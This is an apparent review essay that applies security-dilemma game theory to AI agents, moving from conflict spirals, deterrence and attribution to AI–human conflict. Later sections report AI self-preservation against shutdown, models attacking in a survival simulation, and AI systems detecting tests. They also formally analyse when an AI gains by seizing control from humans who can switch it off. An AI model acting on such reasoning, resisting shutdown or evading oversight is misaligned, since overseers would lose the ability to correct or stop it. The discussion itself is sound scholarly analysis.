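With l = 1 and π = 0.1, that limit is 44%, compared with 33% when the players move simultaneously and g is 0.5. If g rises to 0.8, the limit stays at 44%, but the limit for simultaneous moves falls to 17%. Mutual attack also stops being self-fulfilling at low mistrust, because a peaceful opening will probably get a peaceful answer. The advantage of taking turns disappears when π exceeds g/(1 + l), which is 25% for g = 0.5. This qualifies the usual worry about first-strike advantages, which are dangerous because the other side cannot see the move in time to answer it.

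### Errors that both sides can see

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let the players meet repeatedly and take turns going first. Each player cares only about the current round but remembers what it has seen. The effect of a misreading depends on whether the player whose act was misread knows about it.

Suppose the retailer's agent opens peacefully, the carrier's agent mistakenly logs this as an attack, and the retailer's agent can see the log entry. If the carrier's agent then opens the next round by attacking, the retailer's agent doesn't take this as evidence of expansionism, because any security-seeker with that log would have attacked. The retailer's agent therefore keeps opening peacefully on its turns. Eventually the carrier's agent reads an opening correctly, and because expansionists in this model always attack, it then knows that the retailer's agent is peaceful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky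 prove that two security-seekers whose errors are public eventually settle into peace with probability 1.

Now suppose the retailer's agent cannot see the log, π is 1% and initial mistrust is 10%. The misreading raises the mistrust of the carrier's agent to 92%, so it attacks in round two. The retailer's agent cannot tell whether the carrier's agent is an expansionist, whether it misread round one, or whether the attack is really a peaceful act that the retailer's agent has misread. Its mistrust rises to 85%, well above the 49% at which a first mover stops opening peacefully, so it attacks in round three. The carrier's agent expected that attack whether the retailer's agent was a security-seeker or an expansionist, so its belief doesn't change, and the two agents fight in every later round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap.

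Here, too, reliable observation makes an error harder to forgive. If π were 10%, the retailer's mistrust after round two would rise only to 37%, below the relevant limit of 44%. The retailer's agent would then open round three peacefully, and there would be a 90% chance that the carrier's agent would read the act correctly, which would keep the trap from forming.

The historian Richard English, whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote, described the same difficulty in Northern Ireland: "We all have different starting points for evil." Each side thinks the conflict began with the other's first attack.

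### Short memories and recurring conflict

Players with very short memories can escape the trap, but only temporarily. In another version of the game, each player remembers only the other's most recent opening move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky have in mind two groups whose members change each generation, but an AI agent that starts each session with only the latest log entry would be in a similar position.

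A single misreading still sets off a run of attacks. But as rounds pass, a conflict has had more chances to start by accident, so an attack reveals less about the attacker's type. Eventually a security-seeker that has just seen an attack tries peace again. The next misreading comes soon after this fresh start, so it looks like strong evidence of hostility, and the fighting resumes. This cycle is perfectly regular only because the players can count the rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky had shown in 2014 that players who can't count them produce irregular cycles.

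Their historical illustration is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought in 1851, 1854, 1859–63 and several more times up to 1902. About four decades of relative peace followed before the civil war known as La Violencia began in 1948. Hard-liners, including the Conservative Laureano Gómez, negotiated the power-sharing agreement of 1957, so that war does not seem to have ended because preferences softened. The case fits the model, but changes in a country's parties and economy could produce the same alternation between war and peace.

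### Are tragic spirals rare?

Kydd calls a spiral tragic if both sides are security-seekers. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he concluded that such spirals are probably "a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves". He argued that rational players with decent information are more likely to reach correct beliefs than false ones, so a state that everyone fears has usually given them reason to fear it. He applied this to the Cold War and sided with the traditional account, in which the United States wanted security and the Soviet Union was potentially expansionist.

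Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept the claim for players that meet once but reject it for players that meet indefinitely and have short memories. When players observe each other more accurately, accidental conflicts start less often but last longer, because an act that looks hostile is then stronger evidence that the other side is hostile.

Their formulas can show how much the two positions differ. In the table, 10% of players are expansionists, l = 1 and g = 0.5, and a round counts as a conflict if anyone attacks. The middle columns give the share of conflicts in which both players are security-seekers.

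| Chance of misreading a peaceful act | Players meet once | Players meet repeatedly, with short memories | Rounds between fresh starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 38% | 2 |
| 1% | 4% | 21% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 20% | 118 |

When players meet once, tragic conflicts almost vanish as information improves, as Kydd expected. When they meet repeatedly with short memories, the share levels off at about a fifth, which might still count as small. But if the loss from being caught off guard is four times as large (l = 4), it levels off at about half. Whether tragic spirals are rare therefore depends partly on how vulnerable each side is, as well as on how good its information is.

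The reply to Kydd also depends heavily on the players having short memories. Players that remember everything get permanently trapped only if the very first act is misread, because one correct reading establishes the first mover's type for good. Two security-seekers with full memories and a 0.1% error rate would get trapped in one of a thousand pairings. Kydd's conclusion looks sound for such agents, but much less sound for agents that lose their records.

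Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that a mediator that only helps the two sides observe each other better may achieve little, because the conflicts that still start will last longer. But if mistrust falls along with the error rate, conflict disappears as errors approach zero. A mediator can also tell each side what the other has misread, so that both know about the error.

### What the models assume

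Both players in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game know the payoffs, the error rate and each other's initial level of mistrust, and each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Economists call this common knowledge, and it is a demanding assumption for a theory of fear. It let the retailer's agent, in the example of one-sided mistrust, predict the carrier's attack exactly. If the agent had not known the carrier's 40% level of mistrust, it would have held back and been attacked. Baliga and Sjöström's governments do not know each other's costs, but they all know how those costs are distributed.

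Types never change in the repeated game, so an old observation is as informative as a new one. In practice, a player's type can change when a government loses an election or a developer retrains an agent overnight. If the game allowed such changes, one correctly read peaceful act would no longer establish permanently that a player is peaceful, and even players with perfect memories could become suspicious again.

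The players also give no weight to future rounds. A security-seeker that cared about them might hold back despite its fears, because a successful test of peace would benefit it in many rounds to come. Kydd's later reassurance game depends on that motive. Ignoring the future therefore probably makes the traps look more permanent than they would be between players that plan ahead.

All these spirals occur only when aggression provokes aggression, meaning that the two sides' actions are strategic complements. In chicken, aggression makes the other side back down. Baliga and Sjöström (2009) found in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* that uncertainty in this game sets off a different chain, in which one side's retreat encourages the other's attack.

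Researchers have measured some of the quantities in these models better than others. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite work by Dominic Rohner and colleagues, who found that exposure to ethnic conflict in Uganda in the early 2000s lowered people's general trust in others. They also cite Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues, who found that Croatian villages that happened to receive nationalist Serbian radio meant for Serbs voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties. This is good evidence that messages can frighten people they weren't meant for, although the study measured votes rather than attacks. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that much less is known about π, the chance that a peaceful act looks hostile, and speculate that it is higher in covert and cyber operations.

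The assumption that expansionists always attack may matter most. Under it, a single peaceful act proves that a player is a security-seeker, and players with public errors need that proof to eventually reach peace. If expansionists could wait, they would act peacefully for a few rounds to gain trust, then attack. Security-seekers who allow for this are less reassured by a peaceful act, so fear is harder to remove even when nobody misreads anything.

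## When does looking weak invite an attack?

Some challengers would rather hold back than fight, unlike the expansionists in the models of fear, who always attack. Whether such a challenger attacks depends on how likely it thinks its target is to resist.

### How likely must resistance be?

Suppose a challenger gains v if it attacks and the defender gives way, loses c if the defender resists, and gets nothing if it holds back. If the challenger puts the chance of resistance at q, attacking is worth (1 − q)v − qc. It therefore attacks when

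q < v / (v + c).

If the prize v is 1 and the loss c is 3, the challenger attacks when it thinks resistance is less than 25% likely. If the prize triples, the threshold rises to 50%. If the loss triples instead, it falls to 10%. Challengers that risk very little are hard to deter. For an intruder that risks only a rejected password, c might be 0.1, and with v still at 1, even a 90% chance of resistance would not stop it.

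A false belief about resolve can start a war that neither side would choose if both knew the facts. Suppose a defender would lose 5 by giving way and 3 by fighting, so it will fight. The challenger would gain 1 if the defender gave way and lose 3 if it fought. It has seen only one defender in ten fight, so it puts the chance of a fight at 10% and values an attack at 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. It attacks, the defender fights, and each side loses 3. If the challenger had known that this defender would fight, it would not have attacked, and neither side would have lost anything. Its estimate may have been right for defenders in general and wrong only for this one. The defender could have announced that it would fight, but defenders that would give way have just as much reason to say the same.

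This example assumes that the challenger can't withdraw when it meets resistance. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) makes the same assumption, following Thomas Schelling, because backing down would do too much damage to the attacker's pride and reputation. The paper illustrates this with the Himalayan border, where Chinese and Indian troops began moving into mostly unoccupied territory in 1958 and 1959. Neither government wanted a war, but neither could retreat once it had moved, and they fought in 1962.

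### Fear and opportunism in one game

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) uses one set of payoffs to cover both fear and opportunism. In it, k is a player's own cost of attacking, m is its gain from attacking alone, and d is its loss from holding back while the other attacks.

| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −d |
| Attack | m − k | −k |

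If p is the chance that the other side attacks, attacking beats holding back by

m − k + (d − m)p.

When d is larger than m, a higher p makes attacking more attractive, so the two sides' actions are strategic complements, as in a stag hunt. When m is larger, a higher p makes attacking less attractive, so the actions are strategic substitutes, as in chicken.

| | Frightened player | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
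| Loss from being caught holding back (d) | 5 | 1 |
| Gain from attacking alone (m) | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of attacking (k) | 2 | 4 |
| Attacks if the chance of the other attacking is | above 25% | below 25% |

The opportunist's 25% is the same resistance threshold as before, with v = m − k = 1 and c = k − d = 3. The frightened player's 25% is a limit on mistrust instead.

The distinction between complements and substitutes gives the spiral and deterrence models a common form. In an earlier draft, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) attribute conflict to a lack of trust when actions are complements (toughness makes the other side tougher) and to a failure of deterrence when they are substitutes (toughness makes the other side back down). To choose between firmness and conciliation, it may therefore be enough to know how the other side reacts to toughness, even if its motives are unclear.

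In chicken, a reputation for weakness can reinforce itself. Suppose governments A and B each decide whether to send troops into a disputed valley, with m = 5 and d = 1. Each knows its own cost of sending troops but knows only that the other's is between 0 and 6, with every value equally likely. Each then sends troops half the time.

Now suppose both learn that A's cost lies between 1 and 7. If B carried on as before, A would send troops a third of the time. B, expecting that, would send troops 61% of the time, which would reduce A's rate to 26%. These adjustments would continue until A sent troops 20% of the time and B 70%.

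| | A sends troops | B sends troops | Both do, and clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| A is weaker, and both know it | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| B wrongly thinks A is weaker, and A doesn't know | 50% | 70% | 35% |

B becomes more aggressive whether A is weak or only looks weak. Clashes become rarer when A is weak and both sides know it, because A usually gives way, but they become more common when B wrongly believes A is weak.

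### Which conditions produce which game?

In the 2019 model, two players share a territory and each may demand more of it. If both do, they fight, and if only one does, the other either gives way or fights. The first-mover advantage is the extra chance of winning that a player gets by being the only one to make a demand. Baliga and Sjöström found that the game is a stag hunt only if this advantage is large and conflict does little harm to the players. In all other symmetric cases, the game is chicken.

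A larger first-mover advantage makes being caught holding back worse, which pushes the game towards a stag hunt. It also increases the reward for catching the other side holding back, which pushes the game towards chicken. The first effect is stronger if players mind losing land more than they enjoy gaining the same amount. If they see the territory as all-or-nothing, perhaps because of national prestige, the game stays chicken.

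For example, suppose two equally strong players each hold half the territory, and half is worth 71% as much as the whole. The game is chicken whenever the harm from conflict exceeds 21% of the whole territory's value. If the harm is 10%, the game becomes a stag hunt only when a lone challenger would win more than about 79% of fights.

Making conflict more harmful can make it more likely. As the potential harm grows, each player will give up more land to avoid a fight, so a challenger stands to gain more. The risk of conflict therefore rises with the harm until players would rather surrender everything than fight, and then starts to fall. Baliga and Sjöström think this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, backed the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently convinced that the United States would back down rather than risk a major war.

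All of this assumes that a player who holds back can still give way when challenged. Baliga and Sjöström note that if the danger is a surprise attack that leads straight to fighting, heavy losses from conflict and a large first-mover advantage could together produce a stag hunt. Two network agents that can disable each other's servers within seconds are closer to that case, since neither would have time to concede.

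The type of game also affects whether a defender should want a shield, such as a missile defence, that reduces its losses in a conflict. In chicken, the shield helps by encouraging the other side to back down, but in a stag hunt it can frighten the other side into attacking, at least if the defender would otherwise have surrendered everything. If the defender would have surrendered only part of its territory, the shield helps in both games, because it reduces what a challenger can extract.

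### How outsiders start and stop conflicts

The 2012 model adds an extremist who, unlike government B, knows how willing government A is to fight. The extremist can only send a public message. Everyone knows what the extremist wants, but the message can still reveal something about A.

When actions are complements, a hawkish extremist can start a conflict. The extremist sends a provocative message only when A is wavering, meaning that A would hold back if left alone but attack if it expected B to. B concludes from the provocation that A is about to attack, and attacks unless it would hold back even if attacked. A expects this and attacks too. Silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A is not wavering, and a wavering A would have kept the peace without the extremist. Baliga and Sjöström show that both governments would be better off if there were no extremist.

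They see this pattern in the conflict between India and Pakistan. In December 2001, militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian Parliament. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, moved troops from the Afghan border, where he had sent them after the attacks of 11 September, to the Indian border.

The two governments can't easily agree to ignore provocations, because each would promise restraint whatever it planned to do. A leader who does not retaliate may also look weak to voters, and the fear of this can help drive a spiral. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 US presidential election partly because of his handling of the Iranian hostage crisis.

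When actions are substitutes, the hawkish extremist has no influence but a pacifist does. The pacifist holds a peace rally when their own country, A, is fairly tough but would back down if it expected B to fight. The rally makes A look weak, so B becomes more aggressive and A backs down, which prevents a clash. B benefits from such rallies, and A would ban them if it could.

These results rely on the extremist knowing A's preferences. If the extremist misjudges A, a provocation may lead B to attack while A still holds back.

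### When the defender is unsure what happened

A threat to retaliate is less effective if the defender can't tell whether an attack took place. Acemoglu and Wolitzky apply their model of misread peaceful acts to deterrence. If the challenger never attacked, the defender would ignore every apparent attack as a false alarm, so the challenger could gain by attacking. If it always attacked, the defender would always retaliate, and the challenger would do better not to attack. In equilibrium, the challenger attacks just often enough to make alarms worth taking seriously, and the defender retaliates just often enough that the challenger gains nothing by attacking more.

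Suppose the challenger has the 25% resistance threshold, and the defender is willing to retaliate when it thinks the chance of an attack is at least one third. Suppose also that mistaken retaliation harms a peaceful challenger twice as much as resistance harms an attacking one. If 10% of peaceful acts set off an alarm, the challenger attacks about 5% of the time and the defender retaliates after 29% of alarms. Doubling the false alarm rate to 20% raises those figures to 9% and 36%, so worse information leads to more attacks and more retaliation.

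*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a defender that may blame the wrong attacker. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, others become bolder because the defender suspects them less. Suppose a carrier's AI agent detects a break-in, suspects two partner companies equally, and retaliates only against a company it is at least 40% sure is guilty. If one partner becomes three times as likely to attack as the other, suspicion of the less aggressive partner falls from 50% to 25%, so that partner can attack without fear of retaliation.

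Attackers have exploited the difficulty of identifying who is behind a cyberattack. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because it had earlier hacked Sony Pictures. Investigators can also blame the wrong party when nobody has tried to frame it. In 1998, US investigators at first blamed Iraq for thefts of military data that were routed through servers in Abu Dhabi. The thieves were two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli.

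Better evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender retaliates when it is at least 50% sure it was attacked, and 60 of every 100 alarms are real attacks. It then retaliates after every alarm. A new forensic tool sorts the alarms into two groups of 50, one with 40 real attacks and the other with 20. Alarms in the second group are only 40% likely to be real, so the defender stops retaliating for them. A third of attacks now go unpunished, and attacking becomes more tempting. Baliga and colleagues found that a defender deters better if it can commit to a retaliation policy in advance. The extra retaliation should target attackers that are easy to identify and likely to respond to threats, even if they are not the most aggressive.

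### Taking a little at a time

A defender that would fight to avoid losing everything at once may still give it up piece by piece. The defender that loses 5 by giving up everything and 3 by fighting would fight for the whole. But if a challenger takes a tenth at a time, the defender loses only 0.5 at each step, which is less than it would lose by fighting. After five steps, what remains is worth 2.5, so the defender would not fight even to save all of it. Schelling called this salami tactics.

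His remedy was a tripwire, a line whose crossing the defender treats as a threat to everything behind it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a result by Wolitzky on when a tripwire can work even if the defender has only imperfect readings of the challenger's encroachments. Both sides must care enough about the future, extreme readings must be strong evidence of a large encroachment, and both sides must be able to see the readings. If only the defender sees them, it expects the challenger to be respecting the line, so it is tempted to put a bad reading down to bad luck and let it pass. The challenger then has a reason to push further. For the two companies' network agents, a shared count of password attempts would make a better tripwire than an alarm that only the carrier's agent can see.

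Encroachment also hurts the challenger, because a player that has lost territory has more reason to fight for it later. In one example from the 2019 paper by Baliga and Sjöström, players who ignore the future each challenge 20% of the time, while players who expect another round never challenge in the first. Players are less restrained if the territory makes its new owner stronger or if the original division was very lopsided.

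### Does automation make a threat more believable?

Schelling observed that a driver in a game of chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then knows he must swerve. Handing retaliation to a machine could have a similar effect. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

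In the first experiment, 800 members of the public put the chance of a nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. Twenty percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the threat under Putin's control. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

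The third experiment, with 117 Members of Parliament, gave a different result. The MPs put the chance of a strike at about 39% in both versions, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

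These results modestly support Schelling's idea, but they come from people reading about a crisis, and language models in simulated crises may react differently. Explicit nuclear threats of both kinds also increased support for military spending and reduced support for disarmament among the public in the first experiment, so a threat that wins one confrontation may contribute to a spiral afterwards.

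Respondents in all three experiments were also told that British and US intelligence had confirmed the threat and that the automated system was switched on, which removed a major difficulty. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt on this point could make such threats less effective. Suppose a challenger attacks if it sees less than a 25% chance of resistance. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the machine is on, and expects no resistance if it is off. The challenger will attack, and if the machine is on, war will follow even though the machine's response was certain all along.

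The Soviet Union's Perimeter system left this kind of doubt. Most accounts describe it as passing launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Software makes the problem worse in one respect, because an opponent usually can't see an agent's retaliation rule, or tell whether a developer changed it overnight, the way another driver can see a steering wheel fly out of a window.

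Automatic retaliation also responds to false alarms. In the Acemoglu and Wolitzky example with a 10% error rate, a defender committed to answering 30% of alarms would deter every attack. Every alarm would then be false, so every retaliation would answer an attack that had not happened. A person who realised this would want to stop retaliating, which would make attacking worthwhile again, but a machine following a fixed rule would continue. In 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly showed incoming US missiles, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it had malfunctioned and did not report an attack.

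## Does the security dilemma carry over to AI agents?

The security dilemma arises between parties that have no enforcer above them, cannot be sure of each other's intentions, can hurt each other and want to survive. It is worst when striking first gives an advantage. Whether AI agents meet these conditions depends on the agent. Companies already run agents that can be switched off and that have owners and courts above them. Much of the theoretical work concerns a hypothetical advanced agent that acts on its own behalf and that nobody can reliably stop.

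### Who keeps the peace?

The retailer's and the carrier's agents are not in anarchy as Herz meant it, because the companies have a contract, a court can enforce it, and engineers can switch off either agent. But the agents may exchange dozens of moves in a few seconds, while an engineer needs minutes to intervene and a court needs months. The law probably has its main effect before deployment, when a company that expects to pay for damage decides how aggressive its agent should be.

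Owners do not have full control either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

An advanced agent without an owner would have nobody to sue on its behalf and no property for a court to seize. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving such AIs basic private-law rights, including the rights to make contracts and own property, so that trade with humans becomes worth more to them than violence. They describe many ways in which catastrophic conflict could still arise. A court can't enforce a judgment against an agent strong enough to ignore it, though an agent that owns property would still have something to lose.

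Advanced agents might also escape the security dilemma without an enforcer. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that they could make credible commitments that humans cannot. If so, two agents could commit never to attack each other, but either could also commit to carrying out a threat.

### Harm and hidden intentions

Agents with access to computer networks can already do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI becomes better at cyberattack without becoming equally better at defence, conflict between AI systems could require fewer resources, become more widespread and be harder to detect. Distance offers little protection. Armies weaken as they move away from home, but Goldstein's philosophy paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) notes that AI systems have no obvious equivalent. Unlike governments, owners can withhold the means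 of attack. The carrier can let its agent block traffic but forbid it to touch anyone else's machines, and it loses little by doing so.

An AI agent's intentions look easier to discover than a state's, because the agent leaves logs and runs on files that someone can copy. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), analysts might capture an attacking agent and test it to learn when it would escalate. An aggressor could likewise obtain a system like the one advising its victim and test which attacks that system would tolerate. Copying can therefore calm a frightened defender or help an expansionist find a weak target. Test results also go out of date, since an operator can make a harmless agent aggressive with an update.

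The files do not contain a readable list of goals, either. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading AI systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Developers shape an agent's goals through training, but different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards.

### Does an AI agent want to survive?

States want to survive partly because the ones that didn't care about survival have disappeared. The usual argument that AI agents will also try to survive is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation and gather resources, even if it has no instinct or fear. For example, an agent that has to keep a server running can't do so after someone disables the agent.

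Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examined the leading defences of instrumental convergence and found none strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. This criticism is less damaging to the security dilemma, which requires only that an agent will do some harm to avoid being disabled. However, developers can try to train an agent to accept shutdown, an option with no equivalent for states facing conquest.

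Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a simulated grid where every step used energy and an agent with none left was removed. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack, and nobody told them to survive. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more.

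| Model | Trials with an attack | After adding that it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami concluded that training on human text gives models survival-oriented habits, and that larger models are more aggressive. The second claim doesn't fit the table well, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so 50% may mean three attacks. The instructions also strongly hinted at attacking, by telling the agents that they would "die" without energy and could "attack and kill" others to get it. An agent that robs its neighbour for energy is not acting out of fear of that neighbour, so the test provides little evidence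 about spirals.

In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone. Four of the eight models entered the zone in a third of trials. But the models that always entered got only about half as far north as they did on a safe route, so an agent that stayed out may have done so because it judged the task impossible, not to protect itself.

### Does striking first pay?

An agent with a backup loses less from a surprise attack. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's stag hunt with a first-strike advantage of 0.5, cutting that loss from 1 to 0.25 raises the highest level of mistrust at which peace can last from one third to two thirds. Backups also reduce the first-strike advantage, because an attacker has to find every copy. They help much less against the theft of information, because the carrier can restore a broken server from a backup but can't make stolen customer records private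 again.

An agent on an open network also has to consider others it has not noticed. The Dark Forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, holds that a civilisation should immediately attack any other it detects. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, tests the argument for any agent that has located one other agent and must attack it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent's only goal is to survive as long as possible, and it can never be certain that it has detected every other agent nearby.

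In Dam's main example, the other agent is a known aggressor whose attacks almost always succeed. Over three steps, an agent that strikes first can expect to be present for 2.63 of them, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of 0.72. But an unseen third agent might punish a strike and help an agent that held back. At worst, this would turn the gain into a loss of almost 0.9. Striking is sure to be the better bet only if the chance that an unseen agent acts is no higher than

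0.72 / (0.72 + 0.9) ≈ 44.5%.

Above that threshold, whether to strike depends on what the agent believes unseen agents would do. The threshold falls to about 4% if the agent looks 200 steps ahead, because a third party then has more time to help or harm it.

This undermines any general rule to strike first, even against a proven aggressor, but it doesn't support a general rule of restraint either, because the threshold is below one half for every course of action, including collaboration. The threshold for collaboration can approach 100% if the agent knows its partner completely and can rule out help from strangers. Dam also constructs a case in which striking protects the striker by accident. The strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks before a stronger one does. The stronger enemy is then less sure that the striker will still be there, so it goes elsewhere.

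### An AI and the people who can switch it off

Most formal work on the subject puts humans on one side. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each might then want to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when this would happen. The AI earns 1 per step while it runs, and humans shut it down with probability p at each step. It can instead pay a one-off cost C to seize control, after which nobody can stop it. A reward one step later is worth γ times as much, so γ measures patience. Seizing control pays if

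C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The first term is the value of running forever after a takeover, and the second is the value of cooperating until someone shuts the AI down. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Seizing control pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Never pays |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 |
| 1% | 50 | 49 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 |

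The AI in this model does not value human welfare, but it is still a security-seeker, because it would prefer to cooperate if it faced no risk of shutdown. The more often people use the off-switch, the more the AI gains by removing it.

Saklakov then argues that if the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, no stable peace is possible, because humans will foresee the takeover and shut the AI down first. That conclusion seems too strong, because it depends on the risk of shutdown staying the same even when humans have decided to trust the AI. If trust reduced the risk to zero, the AI would lose by fighting, and the two sides would be in a stag hunt in which peace is possible. This would be hard to achieve because humans would have to give up shutting the AI down before they could be sure of its goals.

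The model also assumes that a takeover never fails. If a failed attempt ended the AI, an AI facing a 1% risk of shutdown would need about a 51% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile with no penalty for trying, and 71% if trying reduced its payoff by 20. Saklakov also relies on a theorem that agents with almost any reward function avoid shutdown. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes what theorems of this kind establish about AI risk. For several advanced AIs, Saklakov only conjectures that a single one with something to gain from seizing power could draw the rest into conflict.

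### Bargains that do not hold

Goldstein asks why humanity would fight an AI that has roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, given that war destroys some of what they are fighting over. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize, each can expect 40% of the prize from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40%. He finds three reasons why such a bargain might fail.

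The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 70%, each values war at 0.56, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely because tests of AI ability are a poor guide to who would win and the two sides have never fought before.

Power may also shift too fast for a peaceful deal to hold. Suppose humans would win a war 90% of the time this year but only 10% next year, a prize of 1 is at stake each year, and war destroys 20% of the prize. War now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humans. If they wait, the AI can give them all of this year's prize, but next year it will accept no less than 0.72, leaving them 0.28. Peace is then worth at most 1.28 to them, so they attack, even though both sides know the odds exactly. A deal over an off-switch has the same problem, because agreeing to one makes the AI weaker in every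 later dispute.

Goldstein's third reason is a lack of shared limits on fighting. Human enemies can spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have no cities or civilians.

Two AI agents could probably agree on limits more easily, because each has servers and data that the other could leave alone. Agents built on the same model may also estimate their chances in similar ways. Sudden shifts in power are harder to avoid, because a company can replace its agent with a much stronger one in an afternoon, while a state needs years to build a fleet.

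When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that neither humanity nor AI would be a single party. He replied that his argument requires only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader doubted that AI would stay near human level for long, and a third compared it to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. If either is right, bargaining models would apply only briefly or not at all. These objections are much weaker for the agents that companies run now, which are many, limited and able to exchange messages.

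### Dominance or restraint?

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by anarchy and power, disagree about what a state should do in a security dilemma. Offensive realists expect it to seek dominance, while defensive realists expect it to stop seeking power once it feels reasonably safe. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* calls them maximizers and satisficers.

John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, starts from five assumptions, which Oxford University Press and other publishers of student guides list in much the same form:

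1. Great powers are the main actors, and no authority stands above them.
2. Every state has some ability to attack.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. States want to survive.
5. States act rationally.

Mearsheimer concludes that a state is safest when it is so strong that other states' intentions no longer matter. In 2026 he was still arguing that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete", according to *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, a summary of his latest article published by India's World. Slenzok (2025) argues in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* that the last three assumptions are either untenable or too weak to support the theory, depending on how they are interpreted.

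Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser represent the defensive side. Waltz argued that states that grab for power usually provoke others into combining against them. Glaser added that cooperation is sometimes a state's safest way to protect itself, particularly when defence is easy and the state can show that it wants only security. Neither argument guarantees peace, and Craig (2025) notes that Waltz, like Mearsheimer, expected anarchy to lead eventually to a war among the major powers.

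There is a good case that offensive realism applies to advanced AI. An agent that proves peaceful today may have different goals after its next round of training, so its rivals always have reason to worry about its intentions. More computing power helps with almost any goal, and an agent that can copy itself might turn a small lead into a decisive one before others could ally against it. Competition could also favour agents that seek power. Rendall and colleagues expect that states will demand AI that serves their own interests, and that AIs that do not put power first will lose influence to those that do.

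The first argument for the defensive view is that an agent that seized computing power would alarm other agents, their owners and governments, and for a long time it would depend on some of them for electricity and chips. Germany's naval buildup before the First World War had a similar effect, driving Britain closer to France and Russia. An agent can also become safer without threatening anyone, by keeping backups and securing its software better. Finally, developers can train an agent for a limited task, so it need not want everything it could get.

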